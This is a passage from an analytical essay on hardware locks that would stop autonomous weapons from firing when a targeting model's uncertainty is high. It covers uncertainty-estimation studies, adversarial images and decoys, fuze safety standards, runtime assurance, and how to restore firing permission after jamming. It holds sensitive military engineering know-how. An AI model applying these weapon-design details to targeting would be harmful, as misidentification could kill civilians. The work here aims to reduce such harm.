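| iAssist | 8 | 6,514 | 96.5% | about 70% | 0.49 |
| GTEA | 20 | 1,954 | 46% | about 33% | 0.42 |

To find the minimum accuracy, the researchers trained the same model design on between 5 and 70 percent of the training data, three times for each amount. They looked for the point where higher uncertainty went with more errors in all three versions, with little variation between them. Below that point, uncertainty was only weakly related to errors, and the relationship changed from one training run to the next. The minimum accuracy differs too much between datasets to give a general rule for weapons. But the results suggest that a lock is a poor remedy for a bad targeting model, because the uncertainty signal means little unless the model is already reasonably good.

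The preprint compares seven estimators. Four use softmax probabilities (entropy, margin, variation ratio and least confidence), two use 30 runs with dropout, and one uses an ensemble of three networks. On EGO4D, their AUROCs for detecting errors ranged only from 0.65 to 0.67, meaning that a randomly chosen error had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct answer about two times in three. When each threshold let through the same share of cases, the resulting decisions matched about 98 percent of the time or more.

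Margin did about as well as 30 runs with dropout, so a lock could use it and need less computation. But combining several estimators would do little to make a lock safer if they approve the same cases, because they would also approve the same wrong ones. All seven relied on models with the same design and training data, so this may be a common-cause failure. A different sensor or different data might partly avoid it, but the preprint did not test that.

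The choice of threshold mattered far more than the choice of uncertainty measure. When the system acted only on the most confident 10 percent of EGO4D cases, the error rate fell from 36.5 to 19.9 percent. Switching from entropy to margin changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Cutting errors by almost half is useful for a robot that can wait for help, but a weapon with the same results would hold fire in nine out of ten cases and still be wrong in about one in five of the rest. The previous section's example weapon, for which a wrongful strike is 99 times as bad as a lawful hit is good, needs an error rate no higher than 1 percent.

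The researchers also used the uncertainty scores to control a simulated robot that had to pass through a narrow gap. As they loosened the threshold, collisions rose from 7 to 35 percent. At equal levels of autonomy, the four main estimators led to almost the same number of collisions. The simulation is very simplified, because it converts seven unrelated activity labels into "left", "straight" and "right" by an arbitrary rule. However, collisions rose substantially when the robot drove straight ahead in doubtful cases instead of waiting. How much a lock helps depends on how safe it is to do nothing, so missile defence is again a hard case.

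The models' uncertainty distinguished new activities from familiar ones no better than chance. The researchers left out about a fifth of the activities in training and then checked whether the models were less certain about them. On EGO4D, the average top probability was 0.74 for the new activities and 0.66 for the familiar ones, so a threshold would have tended to accept the activities that the model could not label correctly. This was probably because new activities shared movements and scenery with familiar ones. When the researchers left out the rarest activities instead, the AUROC on EGO4D rose to 0.67. A fifth of seven or eight activities is only one or two, so these results depend heavily on which ones were left out.

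The preprint's results for damaged recordings are harder to accept. The researchers removed half of the frames from each EGO4D sample, which left an error rate of 38.8 percent. They report that a threshold chosen to let through 80 percent of undamaged samples cut this to 11.5 percent among the damaged samples it let through. If c is the share of damaged samples let through, their errors contribute 0.115c to the overall error rate, and the blocked samples contribute at most 1 − c. These must add up to 0.388, so c can be at most 0.69, and at 0.69 every blocked sample would have to be wrong. A signal with an AUROC of about 0.67 cannot separate errors that cleanly. It would also be odd for a loose threshold to leave fewer errors on damaged samples than the strictest threshold left on undamaged ones (19.9 percent).

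The reported fall from 3.47 to 0.10 percent on iAssist seems to start from the error rate on undamaged data, because the model got 6.5 percent of the damaged samples wrong. On GTEA, the threshold brought no improvement. The preprint also reports that the ranking of errors was about as good on damaged data as on undamaged data. That is plausible, but these error rates are not a sound basis for setting a threshold.

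### Ships and aircraft

Research on military target recognition has only recently taken up uncertainty. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of work on synthetic aperture radar (SAR, which builds detailed images from radar echoes), lists estimating uncertainty and detecting unfamiliar inputs among future tasks. Many radar studies use MSTAR, a collection of images of ten vehicle types, most of them military. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to study calibration. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) argues that MSTAR's images were made under conditions too ideal to show that recognition is solved. *Unified Calibration-Based Failure Prediction Quantization for Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) proposes a single score for both unknown targets and reliability, and reports better results than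 other methods on two popular datasets.

*Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how much results vary. The researchers used six pretrained networks and two sets of satellite radar images of ships, FUSARShip, with a resolution of about 1.5 metres, and OpenSARShip, with a resolution of about 20 metres. They left one type of ship (cargo, fishing or tanker) out of the training data and measured how well each signal separated it from the other two. The table gives the AUROC of the best of the six networks in each case.

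| Unseen type | Images | Softmax | Dropout | Distance to nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | FUSARShip | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Fishing | FUSARShip | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Tanker | FUSARShip | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Cargo | OpenSARShip | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Fishing | OpenSARShip | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Tanker | OpenSARShip | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Distance works well for tankers in the sharp images but fails in the coarse ones, perhaps because tankers and cargo ships look much alike at 20-metre resolution. The table also makes every signal look better than it would be in use, because the best network differs from row to row and a developer can identify it only by testing on the unseen type. The dropout results are weaker evidence about dropout in general, since the researchers applied it only in the small final part of the network. This requires less computation, because a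 computer can process the image once and repeat only the last step, but the resulting signal was close to useless.

Distance was much worse at detecting ordinary mistakes between known types, with an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.57 when training and test images came from the same set. This result supports giving a lock separate tests for ambiguity and novelty, although each extra threshold adds false trips.

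Awais and colleagues also trained the networks on one set of images and tested them on the other. One network trained on the coarse images labelled almost every ship in the sharp images as cargo. It correctly identified 99.8 percent of cargo ships, 0.3 percent of fishing vessels and no tankers. Its overall accuracy was still 64 percent because most of the ships were cargo ships. The distance signals gave no useful warning, with AUROCs of 0.45 and 0.50. When the same kind of network was trained on the sharp images and tested on the coarse ones, the AUROC was about 0.75. A monitor that performs well after one change of sensor may therefore fail after another.

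The aircraft study by Loukovitis and colleagues had better results. The training images showed aeroplanes and helicopters, and drones were the unknown type. The method accepts an object only if its softmax confidence is high enough and its features fit one of the known classes clearly enough. On the benchmark images, it accepted 93 percent of known aircraft at a threshold that also accepted 5 percent of unknown ones. In real flights, however, its AUROC fell from 0.98 on the benchmark to 0.87, and the AUROC of softmax entropy fell from 0.94 to 0.80. The likely causes are changing light, cluttered backgrounds and sensor noise, all of which are common on battlefields.

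In a follow-up, Loukovitis, Karampinis and Voulodimos (2025), in *Fast Post-Hoc Confidence Fusion for 3-Class Open-Set Aerial Object Detection*, trained a small extra network to combine several signals. In real flights it reached an AUROC of 0.90. The results at fixed thresholds show what this would mean for a lock:

| Unknown objects let through | Known aircraft let through | Known aircraft blocked |
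|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 31% |
| 10% | 72% | 28% |
| 20% | 84% | 16% |

If a weapon may attack only known types and meets equal numbers of known and unknown objects, about 93 percent of the objects that pass the strictest of these thresholds are of a known type. With ten unknown objects for every known one, the figure falls to 58 percent, and some of those known objects will still have the wrong label. An AUROC of 0.90 is a good result for this kind of research, but it would not meet a strict firing rule in a place full of unknown objects.

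The extra network had also trained on examples of the unknown objects, taken from the same flights as the test images. The AUROC fell to 0.87 when the researchers instead used everyday objects from a public photo collection, to 0.82 with images from an unrelated set of drone pictures, and to 0.84 with artificial features. None of these versions beat the earlier method, which needs no unknown examples for training. An army can and should collect images of the civilian vehicles it expects to meet, but the collection will lack the objects nobody thought of, which are the main reason for having a novelty detector.

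None of these ship and aircraft experiments used infrared images, which many weapons depend on at night. They also mainly measured how well signals rank cases. Awais and colleagues acknowledge that operational use would require analyzing particular thresholds, including the consequences of errors.

### Deceptive inputs

A deceptive input can make a model both wrong and confident. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that manipulated images can receive high probabilities, although designers often assumed that unknown objects would receive low ones. It also describes a distance-based method that rejected many but not all such images.

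*Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues, 2025) tested whether altered images could fool a neural network meant for clearing mines and unexploded ordnance. The network sorted simulated images into grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets, processing each image 100 times with dropout. It classified all 248 test images correctly. The researchers then altered one grenade image in five ways that a person would not notice, and the network mislabelled every version.

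The original image had an uncertainty of 0.22. Two of the altered versions scored 2.45 and 5.61, and a lock would easily have stopped those. The other three scored 0.28, 0.43 and 0.56. A noisy image that the network labelled correctly scored 0.84, so any threshold high enough to allow that image would also have allowed three of the five deceptive versions. The researchers present higher uncertainty as a useful warning of manipulation, which is fair for the two extreme cases. They accept that it may not work against every kind of attack, and results from a single image cannot show how often it would work.

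These alterations were made to an image file, which an enemy usually cannot do inside a weapon's camera. But an enemy can also alter physical objects, and Lekhak and colleagues mention earlier studies in which stickers on traffic signs and patterns on clothing fooled recognition systems. Their test was also easier than real conditions because no opponent was trying to keep the uncertainty low.

A good decoy, such as a realistic inflatable tank, needs no subtle manipulation because its features lie near those of the tanks in the training data. Every network in an ensemble is therefore likely to agree on the label. Running more estimators on the same image will not help, though another sensor might if the decoy lacks, say, a tank's heat or weight.

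### Which errors a lock would catch

An uncertainty signal is most likely to help when the object is of a known type but the image is poor. Noise, blur or a partly hidden vehicle can leave several labels with similar probabilities, which shows up even in the margin. Lamaakal and colleagues reached an AUROC of up to 0.92 for detecting failures on small image and audio tasks. Other tasks are much harder, as the 0.67 on EGO4D shows. Some damage also barely changes the signal. Random noise in the EGO4D recordings altered average uncertainty by less than 1 percent.

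Whether the lock catches an unfamiliar object depends on whether the network's features happen to separate it from the known classes. A drone may stand out from the aeroplanes in the training data, while a new type of ship, such as a tanker, may not stand out from the cargo ships. Developers can test this only with objects they have thought of, so a good average result gives limited reassurance about the next unfamiliar object. Deception is a harder problem because the enemy chooses the object and can look for one that the lock misses.

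The signal also misses unlawful targets that the model identifies correctly, such as a tank whose crew has surrendered. A better model would be more certain about that tank, so the lock would be less likely to trip.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) argues more generally that a model's confidence in an action cannot establish that the action is safe. Its author heads a company in this field and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. In one of the paper's examples, a warehouse robot needs 0.95 metres to stop but can rely on only 0.8 metres of free space because its view is obstructed. It should not go ahead, however confident its planning model is. A weapon would likewise need separate evidence about who is near the target and whether its information is still current, and a lock that monitors only the targeting model has neither.

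## Engineering: how a hardware abort would be designed

Since at least 2007, roboticists have proposed autonomous weapons that can block their own attacks. In the best-known proposals, software checks each attack against stored rules and stops it if it breaks them. Fuze makers have decades of experience with physical barriers that keep a warhead from exploding too early. A hardware lock has to use a software estimate of uncertainty to control a barrier as dependable as a fuze's.

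### Earlier proposals for a machine veto

Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, drew attention to a 117-page report by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who called his own first steps "very preliminary". Arkin's "ethical governor" is a program between the software that proposes an attack and the parts of the robot that would carry it out. An attack has to pass four checks:

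1. The robot's certainty about the target must exceed a threshold that people set before the mission. If it doesn't, the robot can look for a better view.
2. The attack must break none of the stored prohibitions, such as those on hitting hospitals or leaving the mission area.
3. At least one standing instruction must require the attack.
4. The governor must find a weapon and a release point that keep the expected harm to bystanders acceptable, given the target's importance.

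The governor therefore already had an uncertainty threshold. Arkin's group assumed that reliable certainty figures would eventually be available, but the experiments in the previous section show that this is a large assumption.

The group tested a prototype on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor suppressed the attack because a cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi. The drone had already identified the enemy confidently in both scenarios, so these runs tested the rules but provided little evidence about the threshold.

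Georgia Tech's press notice *Ethical Guide for Robot Warriors in the Works* (2009) described the governor as a package of "software and hardware". However, the published prototype was a program in a simulator that stopped an attack by sending a software message. Arkin could not tell *Communications of the ACM* whether the Pentagon intended to use the design.

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, objected that the governor might block many legitimate attacks and proposed a "codified key" instead. Each time the weapon senses a target, it builds a new key, which is a time-stamped record of what the target appears to be, what it is doing and what else is nearby. The key activates one of 14 rules, which may allow an attack, forbid it or require a human operator's input. A sensor or hardware fault prevents the attack. A missile can also abort in flight, as in Musandu's example,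 where what looks like a man planting a roadside bomb turns out to be a toddler playing marbles.

If a key activates several rules at once, the weapon cancels all the resulting actions and waits for another key. This is a sensible default for firing, but it works badly for other actions. One of Musandu's rules disarms a weapon that can no longer move, and another destroys it. A weapon that broke down would activate both rules and might carry out neither action, so designers need to choose a default for each action.

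Musandu also holds that a weapon may use what it has learned without supervision to restrain an attack, but never to start one. This principle is useful for a lock because a monitor that can only withhold fire, even an unreliable one, cannot directly cause an attack that the weapon would not otherwise have made. Musandu wrote no code and built no hardware.

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, argue for a narrower veto called minimally just AI. They think that software reasoning about everything the law permits would be complex and prone to fatal errors. Their weapon would look only for protected places, signs of surrender, and protected symbols such as the red cross. If it unexpectedly found one in the target area, it would abort the strike, even if a person had ordered it. The rules would be "hard-coded", meaning fixed in advance, but the article presents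 only a concept and no built hardware.

Such a veto stops an attack only if it recognises something, whereas an uncertainty-triggered lock stops an attack when recognition is doubtful. Suppose the targeting model confidently labels an ambulance as a military truck. The uncertainty signal is low, so only the veto's search for a red cross can save the ambulance. If mud covers the cross, the search finds nothing, but the lock may still stop the attack if the mud also raises the uncertainty signal. A weapon could use both safeguards.

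An enemy could paint red crosses on its tanks. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is illegal and that armed forces could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. They also consider markings designed to fool neural networks. One group of researchers altered stop signs so that a network always read them as speed-limit signs, but another group found no such errors in a system that first located the sign in the scene. Galliott and Scholz call for more research and for sharing the software and images openly so that many people can test them.

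### What fuzes already do

A fuze keeps a munition from exploding during storage, transport and launch, and then sets it off at the target. In a US Army presentation, *Proving Fuze Safety*, Redington (2024) explains that fuzes up to the First World War mostly relied on one safety mechanism. During the Second World War, designers began to require two independent physical conditions before a fuze could arm. Redington notes that most of the rules exist because soldiers and civilians were killed.

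The US rules are in MIL-STD-1316, and NATO's are in STANAG 4187, which *MIL-STD-1316E* lists among its related international agreements. The current edition of the US standard is *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (US Military, 2017). In *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (2012), Chris Janow, who chaired the US Army's fuze safety board, described the main changes while that edition was still a draft. Several of the principles in these standards would also apply to a lock.

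A fuze is safe by default. It arms only after sensing a sequence of physical conditions that occur during and after launch, so it needs positive evidence of a launch. It must have at least two safety features that can each prevent arming, and they must respond to different conditions, such as the acceleration of launch and the airflow in flight. Dropping a crate might imitate one of these conditions but is unlikely to imitate both.

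The safety features must also be separate from the munition's other functions, and the logic that controls arming must do nothing else. Fowler (1999) explains in *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles*, a US Navy report, that every extra function makes a satisfactory design harder to find and draws attention away from safety. A lock that ran as a program on the targeting computer would break this rule.

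In some fuzes, a solid barrier keeps a sensitive detonator from setting off the main explosive until the fuze arms. Others have no sensitive explosive to isolate, so their safety depends on breaks in the supply of firing energy. For this second type, Janow lists at least three breaks controlled by at least two safety features. At least one break must be "dynamic", meaning that it passes energy only while a changing signal operates it, so a component stuck in one position passes none. The lock needs the same property because it must block firing if its monitor is dead or frozen.

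Firing energy must not remain in a weapon after it fails. *MIL-STD-1316E* required the fuze to get rid of this energy within 30 minutes of a failure or the end of its arming life. The draft of the next edition replaced the fixed limit with the shortest practical time. Nuclear weapons use strong links, a more demanding form of isolation.

These rules mainly protect the people who store, carry and launch the weapon. Fowler notes that the standard normally does not cover target detection, so a fuze can meet every requirement and still set off a warhead above a school bus. A lock would apply the same principles to the danger of hitting the wrong target.

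The lock would also probably have to supplement the existing safety features. Under the rules Janow describes, software that directly controls a safety feature needs detailed analysis and testing to show that no design weakness or credible software failure can compromise the feature. That would be hard to show for a neural network that estimates its own errors. If the lock replaced one of the two standard features, the launch crew would be less safe.

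Commanders would notice the loss of reliability from another barrier. Fowler gives a reliability target of up to 99.5 percent for the device that arms the warhead and warns that making it safer does not normally make it more reliable. If a lock also blocked 10 percent of correct attacks, the chance that both the device and the lock would allow a correct attack would fall to about 90 percent.

### Runtime assurance

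Engineers who build aircraft and robots often use complex software that they cannot fully verify. In a method called runtime assurance, they add a simple monitor that they can verify and let it overrule the complex software. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple, well-understood one. A decision module keeps checking whether the simple controller could still bring the machine back to safety, and gives it control if the margin becomes too small. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft, describes a similar arrangement with a complex function, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions.

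The monitor can be simple when it can use a formula from physics. The warehouse robot that Or describes moves at 1.2 metres per second. It travels 0.30 metres before its brakes respond and 0.45 metres while braking. With a margin of 0.20 metres, it needs the 0.95 metres mentioned earlier. A few lines of code can compare this distance with the free space ahead, regardless of the planning model's output.

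No comparable formula can determine whether a warm shape on a road is a tank. The monitor that estimates this is also a learned model, perhaps as complex as the targeting model. The lock therefore has the same layout as runtime assurance but lacks its main advantage, a monitor simple enough to verify.

Designers can recover part of that advantage by separating the learned estimate from the steps that follow it. The learned monitor outputs only a number, and a small circuit checks that the number is recent, lies in the valid range and does not exceed the threshold. Engineers can test this circuit exhaustively, but not the network that produces the number.

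The circuit could also enforce limits that need no image recognition, such as a permitted area and a time after which the weapon may not fire. One cautious way to handle errors in these checks, described by Or, is to allow an action only if it is acceptable in every state the machine might plausibly be in. If a munition's estimate of the target's position could be wrong by up to 80 metres, it would be allowed to attack only targets that appear to be at least 80 metres inside the permitted area.

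### The parts of the lock

With these principles, the lock would have six parts:

1. **Separate sensing.** The monitor gets its own view of the target, ideally from a different kind of sensor, such as a radar alongside a camera. Netting that fools the camera may not fool the radar. If the monitor and the targeting model share one camera, a single deception can defeat both, which is a common-cause failure. On a cheap munition, weight and price may rule out another sensor.
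2. **Monitor.** A separate processor with its own power supply turns the sensor data into the uncertainty signal. The targeting software cannot change the monitor's program or its output.
3. **Threshold comparison.** The small circuit compares the signal with the threshold. It treats a missing, frozen or impossible value as too high.
4. **Time-limited permission.** If the signal is low enough, the circuit permits fire for a fraction of a second. The permission lapses unless the monitor renews it.
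5. **Barrier.** Energy or a firing signal can pass only while the weapon has both a fire decision and a current permission. Without both, the firing path stays disconnected.
6. **Log.** The lock records what the sensors observed, what the targeting software proposed, the uncertainty signal, the threshold and the decision.

Designers should choose the lifetime of each permission carefully. Suppose the monitor produces ten estimates per second and each permission lasts 0.25 seconds. The weapon can then tolerate one missed estimate but loses permission after two in a row. A munition diving at 50 metres per second covers 12.5 metres in 0.25 seconds. If the monitor were as slow as the 30 dropout runs in the earlier example, permissions would have to last longer, and the weapon would be acting on outdated information about the scene.

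A munition that destroys itself when it attacks also destroys its log, unless it has already transmitted the records. One that holds fire may return with its log intact. Investigators could therefore end up with good records of refused shots and poor records of the attacks that went ahead, which would include any confident errors that passed the lock.

Designers must also decide who can change the threshold. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes military platforms whose rules-of-engagement software can change without any change to the hardware, and whose AI models can be updated within hours. Setting the threshold in software would be useful because the right value depends on the mission, as the decision theory above showed. But a mistaken or malicious update could raise the threshold until the lock never tripped. Fixing the threshold in hardware would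 prevent this, but nobody could then adapt it to a new town.

One compromise is to fix an upper limit in the hardware and let software choose only a stricter value. Setting the limit before launch could require two people. Arkin's design used this kind of "two-key" permission for changes to the stored laws of war. The lock should also refuse permission when it detects a new version of the targeting model and nobody has tested the threshold with that version, because the same uncertainty value may correspond to a different error rate.

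### A refused shot

The loitering munition over the road now has a lock that trips above 0.01. A combine harvester under camouflage netting comes into view. The targeting model labels it a tank with a score of 0.97, and the software outputs a fire decision.

The monitor detects that the object's radar return is unlike those of the tanks in its training data and estimates a 0.08 probability that the identification is wrong. Because this is above the 0.01 limit, the circuit issues no permission, and the firing path stays disconnected. Even if the targeting software repeats its fire decision with every new video frame, the fuze cannot arm.

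The munition could still dive into the harvester without exploding, so the lock also has to signal the guidance software to break off the approach and return to circling. Because this step relies on software, the hardware guarantees that the warhead stays inert but not where the drone goes. A physical guarantee against the dive would require a separate trusted controller that could take over the steering, which is much closer to full runtime assurance.

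After the munition returns to circling, the log holds the image, the score of 0.97, the signal of 0.08 and the refusal. An operator who still has a radio link can look at the image and cancel the attack for good.

Everything after the monitor outputs 0.08 is ordinary safety engineering, which designers can make extremely dependable, but the 0.08 itself is a statistical estimate. If the monitor had output 0.005 for the same harvester, the circuit would have worked as designed and connected the firing path.

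### A reliable barrier with an unreliable trigger

Fuze designers calculate how likely a failure is by breaking it into smaller events. If an accident requires two independent faults, they multiply their probabilities. Redington lists the limits for unintended arming: one in a million before launch, one in 10,000 before the munition leaves the launch tube and one in 1,000 before it is a safe distance away.

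The Army's fuze safety board advises analysts to assume that software has a failure probability of around 100 percent, which saves them from analysing every path through a complex program. A fuze can still pass if an independent barrier keeps the software's trigger signal from having any effect and fails only once in a million cases, because the probability of an accident is then 1 × 0.000001.

The first half of this reasoning works well for a lock. Analysts can assume that the targeting software will command fire on everything, including buses, and ask what the lock would stop. But the monitor that gives the lock permission to open is also software. Under the same convention, analysts would have to assume that the monitor always grants permission, so they could give the lock no credit for preventing those shots.

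Measured error rates give a less severe result. Suppose the monitor wrongly clears 5 percent of mistaken identifications and the barrier wrongly connects once in a million cases. The chance that a mistaken attack gets through is then about 5.0001 percent. Making the barrier a thousand times more reliable would leave that chance at about 5 percent, while halving the monitor's errors would cut it to about 2.5 percent. Even 5 percent is optimistic, because a monitor set that strictly blocked almost a third of known aircraft in the experiments described earlier.

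A physical barrier is still worth having because it protects against a crashed program, a faulty update or an intruder who has taken over the targeting computer. A software veto on that same computer might fail in all of these cases. However, only spending on a better monitor protects against wrong identifications.

Fuze engineers count an accidentally armed fuze as a safety failure even if nothing explodes, in line with Fowler's definition. Developers of a lock could likewise count every permission to attack a wrong target as an error, even if the weapon did not attack. This would give them far more cases to learn from than wrongful attacks alone.

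### Getting permission back

The lock has blocked a strike on the harvester, and the munition is still circling. If the next frame produces a signal of 0.009, a simple threshold rule would immediately let it fire.

In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli describes a loitering munition that loses its data link and satellite navigation and correctly gives up its permission to engage. Then the link briefly returns, or the target track steadies for a few seconds. If the system restores permission by simply reversing the steps that removed it, full permission returns as soon as one value crosses its limit. An enemy can exploit this by switching a jammer on and off, which may be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming.

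Oktenli's answer is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." A weapon should lose permission at the first failure of a required condition. It should regain permission only after sustained good evidence, confirmation from an independent source, new input from an operator or some combination of these. One clean frame after 30 seconds of corrupted ones should not restore permission. Hysteresis is the engineering term for this difference between the conditions for switching off and switching on. A household thermostat uses it to stop a boiler from switching on and off every few seconds.

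In the earlier example of a bus seen in 30 images, the chance of at least one wrong clearance was 45 percent. Requiring three clearances in a row cuts the chance of a wrong release to about 0.02 percent. If the monitor clears a real tank in 90 percent of images, getting three clearances in a row takes fewer than four images on average, so the requirement adds little delay.

As before, this holds only if the images are independent. Whatever made the bus look like a tank in one frame will probably still be there in the next, and a motionless decoy can satisfy any waiting period. Persistence therefore protects well against flickering interference but poorly against deception, where confirmation from another sensor matters more.

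Oktenli would also tie the permission to the evidence it was based on. If the sensor frame, target track, navigation estimate or model version changes before the shot, the old permission should no longer count. Suppose the munition regains permission to attack a tank, and a bus then passes in front of it. The tracking software may jump to the bus and keep the same target number. A permission not tied to the tank's track and images would then apply to the bus. Musandu's time-stamped keys had a similar purpose, but Oktenli specifies more fully what should cancel a permission.

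The lock would need to apply this rule in its own trusted circuit. If the targeting computer determined whether the target was still the same, a tracking error could transfer the permission to the bus. But matching a track to earlier images is another recognition task, so the circuit cannot do all of it with simple logic. The circuit can at least cancel every permission when the track number changes, when the position jumps or when the targeting software reports a new object.

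Oktenli sets no universal recovery time because a short-range defence under mass attack needs different conditions from a munition near civilians. Instead, he proposes that each programme define in advance what evidence every action requires, and have lawyers and operators review those requirements. Testers would then attack the recovery process with pulsed jamming and brief clean intervals, and plot which actions the weapon was permitted to take at each point in the attack. Oktenli presents no test results, so the proposal has to be judged on its reasoning.

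An enemy could jam continuously to make an area safe from the weapon. Oktenli argues that leaving the weapon with full authority would not defeat the jamming and would only let it fire on bad evidence. That is a good argument for holding fire, but jamming can still give the enemy some protection. Oktenli limits the loss by letting the weapon keep every permission that the jamming has not undermined. It may still navigate, follow the target, relay data or return to a chosen area, and it might engage some kinds of target if several onboard sensors still agree.

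A person can also release the lock. In Arkin's design, the robot would explain why it had refused, and two people would have to approve the attack. Military lawyers would receive a message for later review, which Arkin hoped would discourage illegal attacks. This procedure is useful when the humans have better information than the monitor, for example because a soldier can see the vehicle. It is less useful if they have only the same blurred image, because their approval would release the lock without making the target any more certain.

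### What the weapon does after a trip

Holding fire is usually simple before launch. A barrier in the ignition system can keep a missile on its launcher, where it remains available for another attempt, and nobody has to decide where it should come down. A separate US standard, *MIL-STD-1901 Revision A* (2002), covers the safety of rocket and missile motor ignition.

After launch, there is no completely harmless state.

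| Response | What happens | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Loiter | The weapon circles and checks again | It may run out of power or be shot down over people |
| Divert | It flies home or to an empty area | It needs working navigation, and the area may no longer be empty |
| Self-neutralise | It gets rid of its firing energy and lands or falls | It can hit someone, and the explosive remains |
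| Self-destruct | It explodes away from the target | Fragments can fall on people below |

Even an inert drone can kill on impact. A 10-kilogram munition at 50 metres per second has 12,500 joules of kinetic energy, as much as a one-tonne car at 18 kilometres per hour. The unexploded warhead can also injure whoever finds it later. Redington notes that safety boards have to consider unexploded ordnance as well as accidents during launch.

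A loitering munition should probably circle until it has just enough power left to reach a safe area, then fly there and neutralise itself on arrival. The last safe moment to divert is a simple physics calculation. If the safe area is 6 kilometres away and the munition cruises at 30 metres per second, it needs 200 seconds of power for the flight, plus a reserve for wind. This part of the design can use ordinary runtime assurance.

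A fast missile has fewer choices. It cannot circle, and it may have only seconds in which to turn away.

These differences affect whether a weapon should be fail-safe or fail-operational. A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, usually because it has spare components. An airliner's flight controls must be fail-operational because switching them off in the air would be unsafe. For most armed drones, the firing path should be fail-safe and the navigation fail-operational. A drone whose monitor failed would then stop attacking but could still fly to a safe area.

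A weapon that defends people may also need to keep firing after a fault. Designers could give its lock three monitors and require permission from at least two before the weapon can fire. In a simple example, each monitor has a 1 percent chance of breaking down during the mission, and a working monitor clears 5 percent of wrong targets.

| Rule for permission | Weapon loses its ability to fire through breakdowns | Working monitors clear a wrong target |
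|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1% | 5% |
| All of three monitors | 3% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three monitors | 0.03% | 0.7% |

On these figures, the two-of-three rule is better than a single monitor on both measures. The breakdown figures are plausible if the monitors have separate processors and power supplies. The wrong-target figures hold only if the monitors also make independent mistakes. If all three use the same camera and training data, they may clear the same wrong targets, and the last column could be close to 5 percent in every row.

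Spare monitors also cannot help an interceptor when all of them are working and all measure uncertainty above the threshold for firing. Holding fire is not safe for the ship, so the designers have to loosen the threshold, give the ship another defence, or leave the decision to a person who may have only seconds to make it.

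## Reliability and testing: what a lock can be shown to achieve

For each object that a weapon with a lock examines, the probability of a wrongful attack is

P(wrongful fire) = P(model errs and decides to fire) × P(lock misses the error, given that it occurred)

Suppose the targeting model wrongly decides to fire on 1 percent of objects, and the lock misses 5 percent of those errors. The weapon then wrongly fires on 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of objects, or 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in 100 without a lock. If the lock instead misses 60 percent of the errors because it shares sensors and training data with the model, the rate is 0.006, or about 1 in 167.

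Developers could easily underestimate the second factor by testing the monitor on a general collection of difficult images. A monitor that misses 5 percent of the bad images in that collection may miss a larger share of the model's wrong fire decisions, because those involve objects that looked enough like a target to fool a trained network and may well fool the monitor too. Both factors should therefore come from the same test, which runs the monitor on the model's own errors.

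### Errors with a shared cause

Common-cause failures limit what a better monitor can achieve. Suppose 58 percent of the model's wrong fire decisions have a cause that always makes the lock fail too, and the lock misses 5 percent of the rest. The lock then misses about 60 percent of all wrong fire decisions (0.58 + 0.42 × 0.05). If developers improve the monitor until the lock misses only 1 percent of the rest, the total falls only to about 58 percent. A much larger reduction would require removing the shared causes.

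Adding safeguards does not guarantee reliability. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, notes that two space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig were lost despite multiple technical redundancies.

Designers can try to make the monitor differ from the targeting model in architecture, sensor, training data or supplier. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) tested differences in architecture and sensor in a driving simulator. They ran object detectors on 2,000 images per camera and counted the objects that both detectors in a pair got wrong.

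| Second detector | Objects that both get wrong | Approximate share of the first detector's errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 100% |
| Older model from the same family | 15.6% | 80% |
| Same model, camera 30 cm to the side | 15.5% | 80% |
| Different architecture | 7.8% | 40% |

If two equally good detectors erred independently, the second would repeat only about 19 percent of the first one's errors. Even in the best pair in the table, the second detector repeats far more than that. The second camera was of the same type as the first and had almost the same view, so its poor result is weak evidence of what adding a radar would achieve. The counts also include objects that the detectors missed, which would not make a weapon fire, so these percentages can't be used directly in the formula.

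Training two networks on different data may reduce their shared errors more than giving them different architectures. According to *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), two copies of one network trained on different image collections shared fewer errors than two different networks trained on the same collection. The suggested reason is that any flexible network will learn the same shortcuts from the same data. If most of the tanks in a collection stand on dirt tracks, every network trained on it may treat a dirt track as evidence of a tank. Relabelling the same images is probably not enough, since *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) reports that classifiers still made similar judgements after training with different sets of labels.

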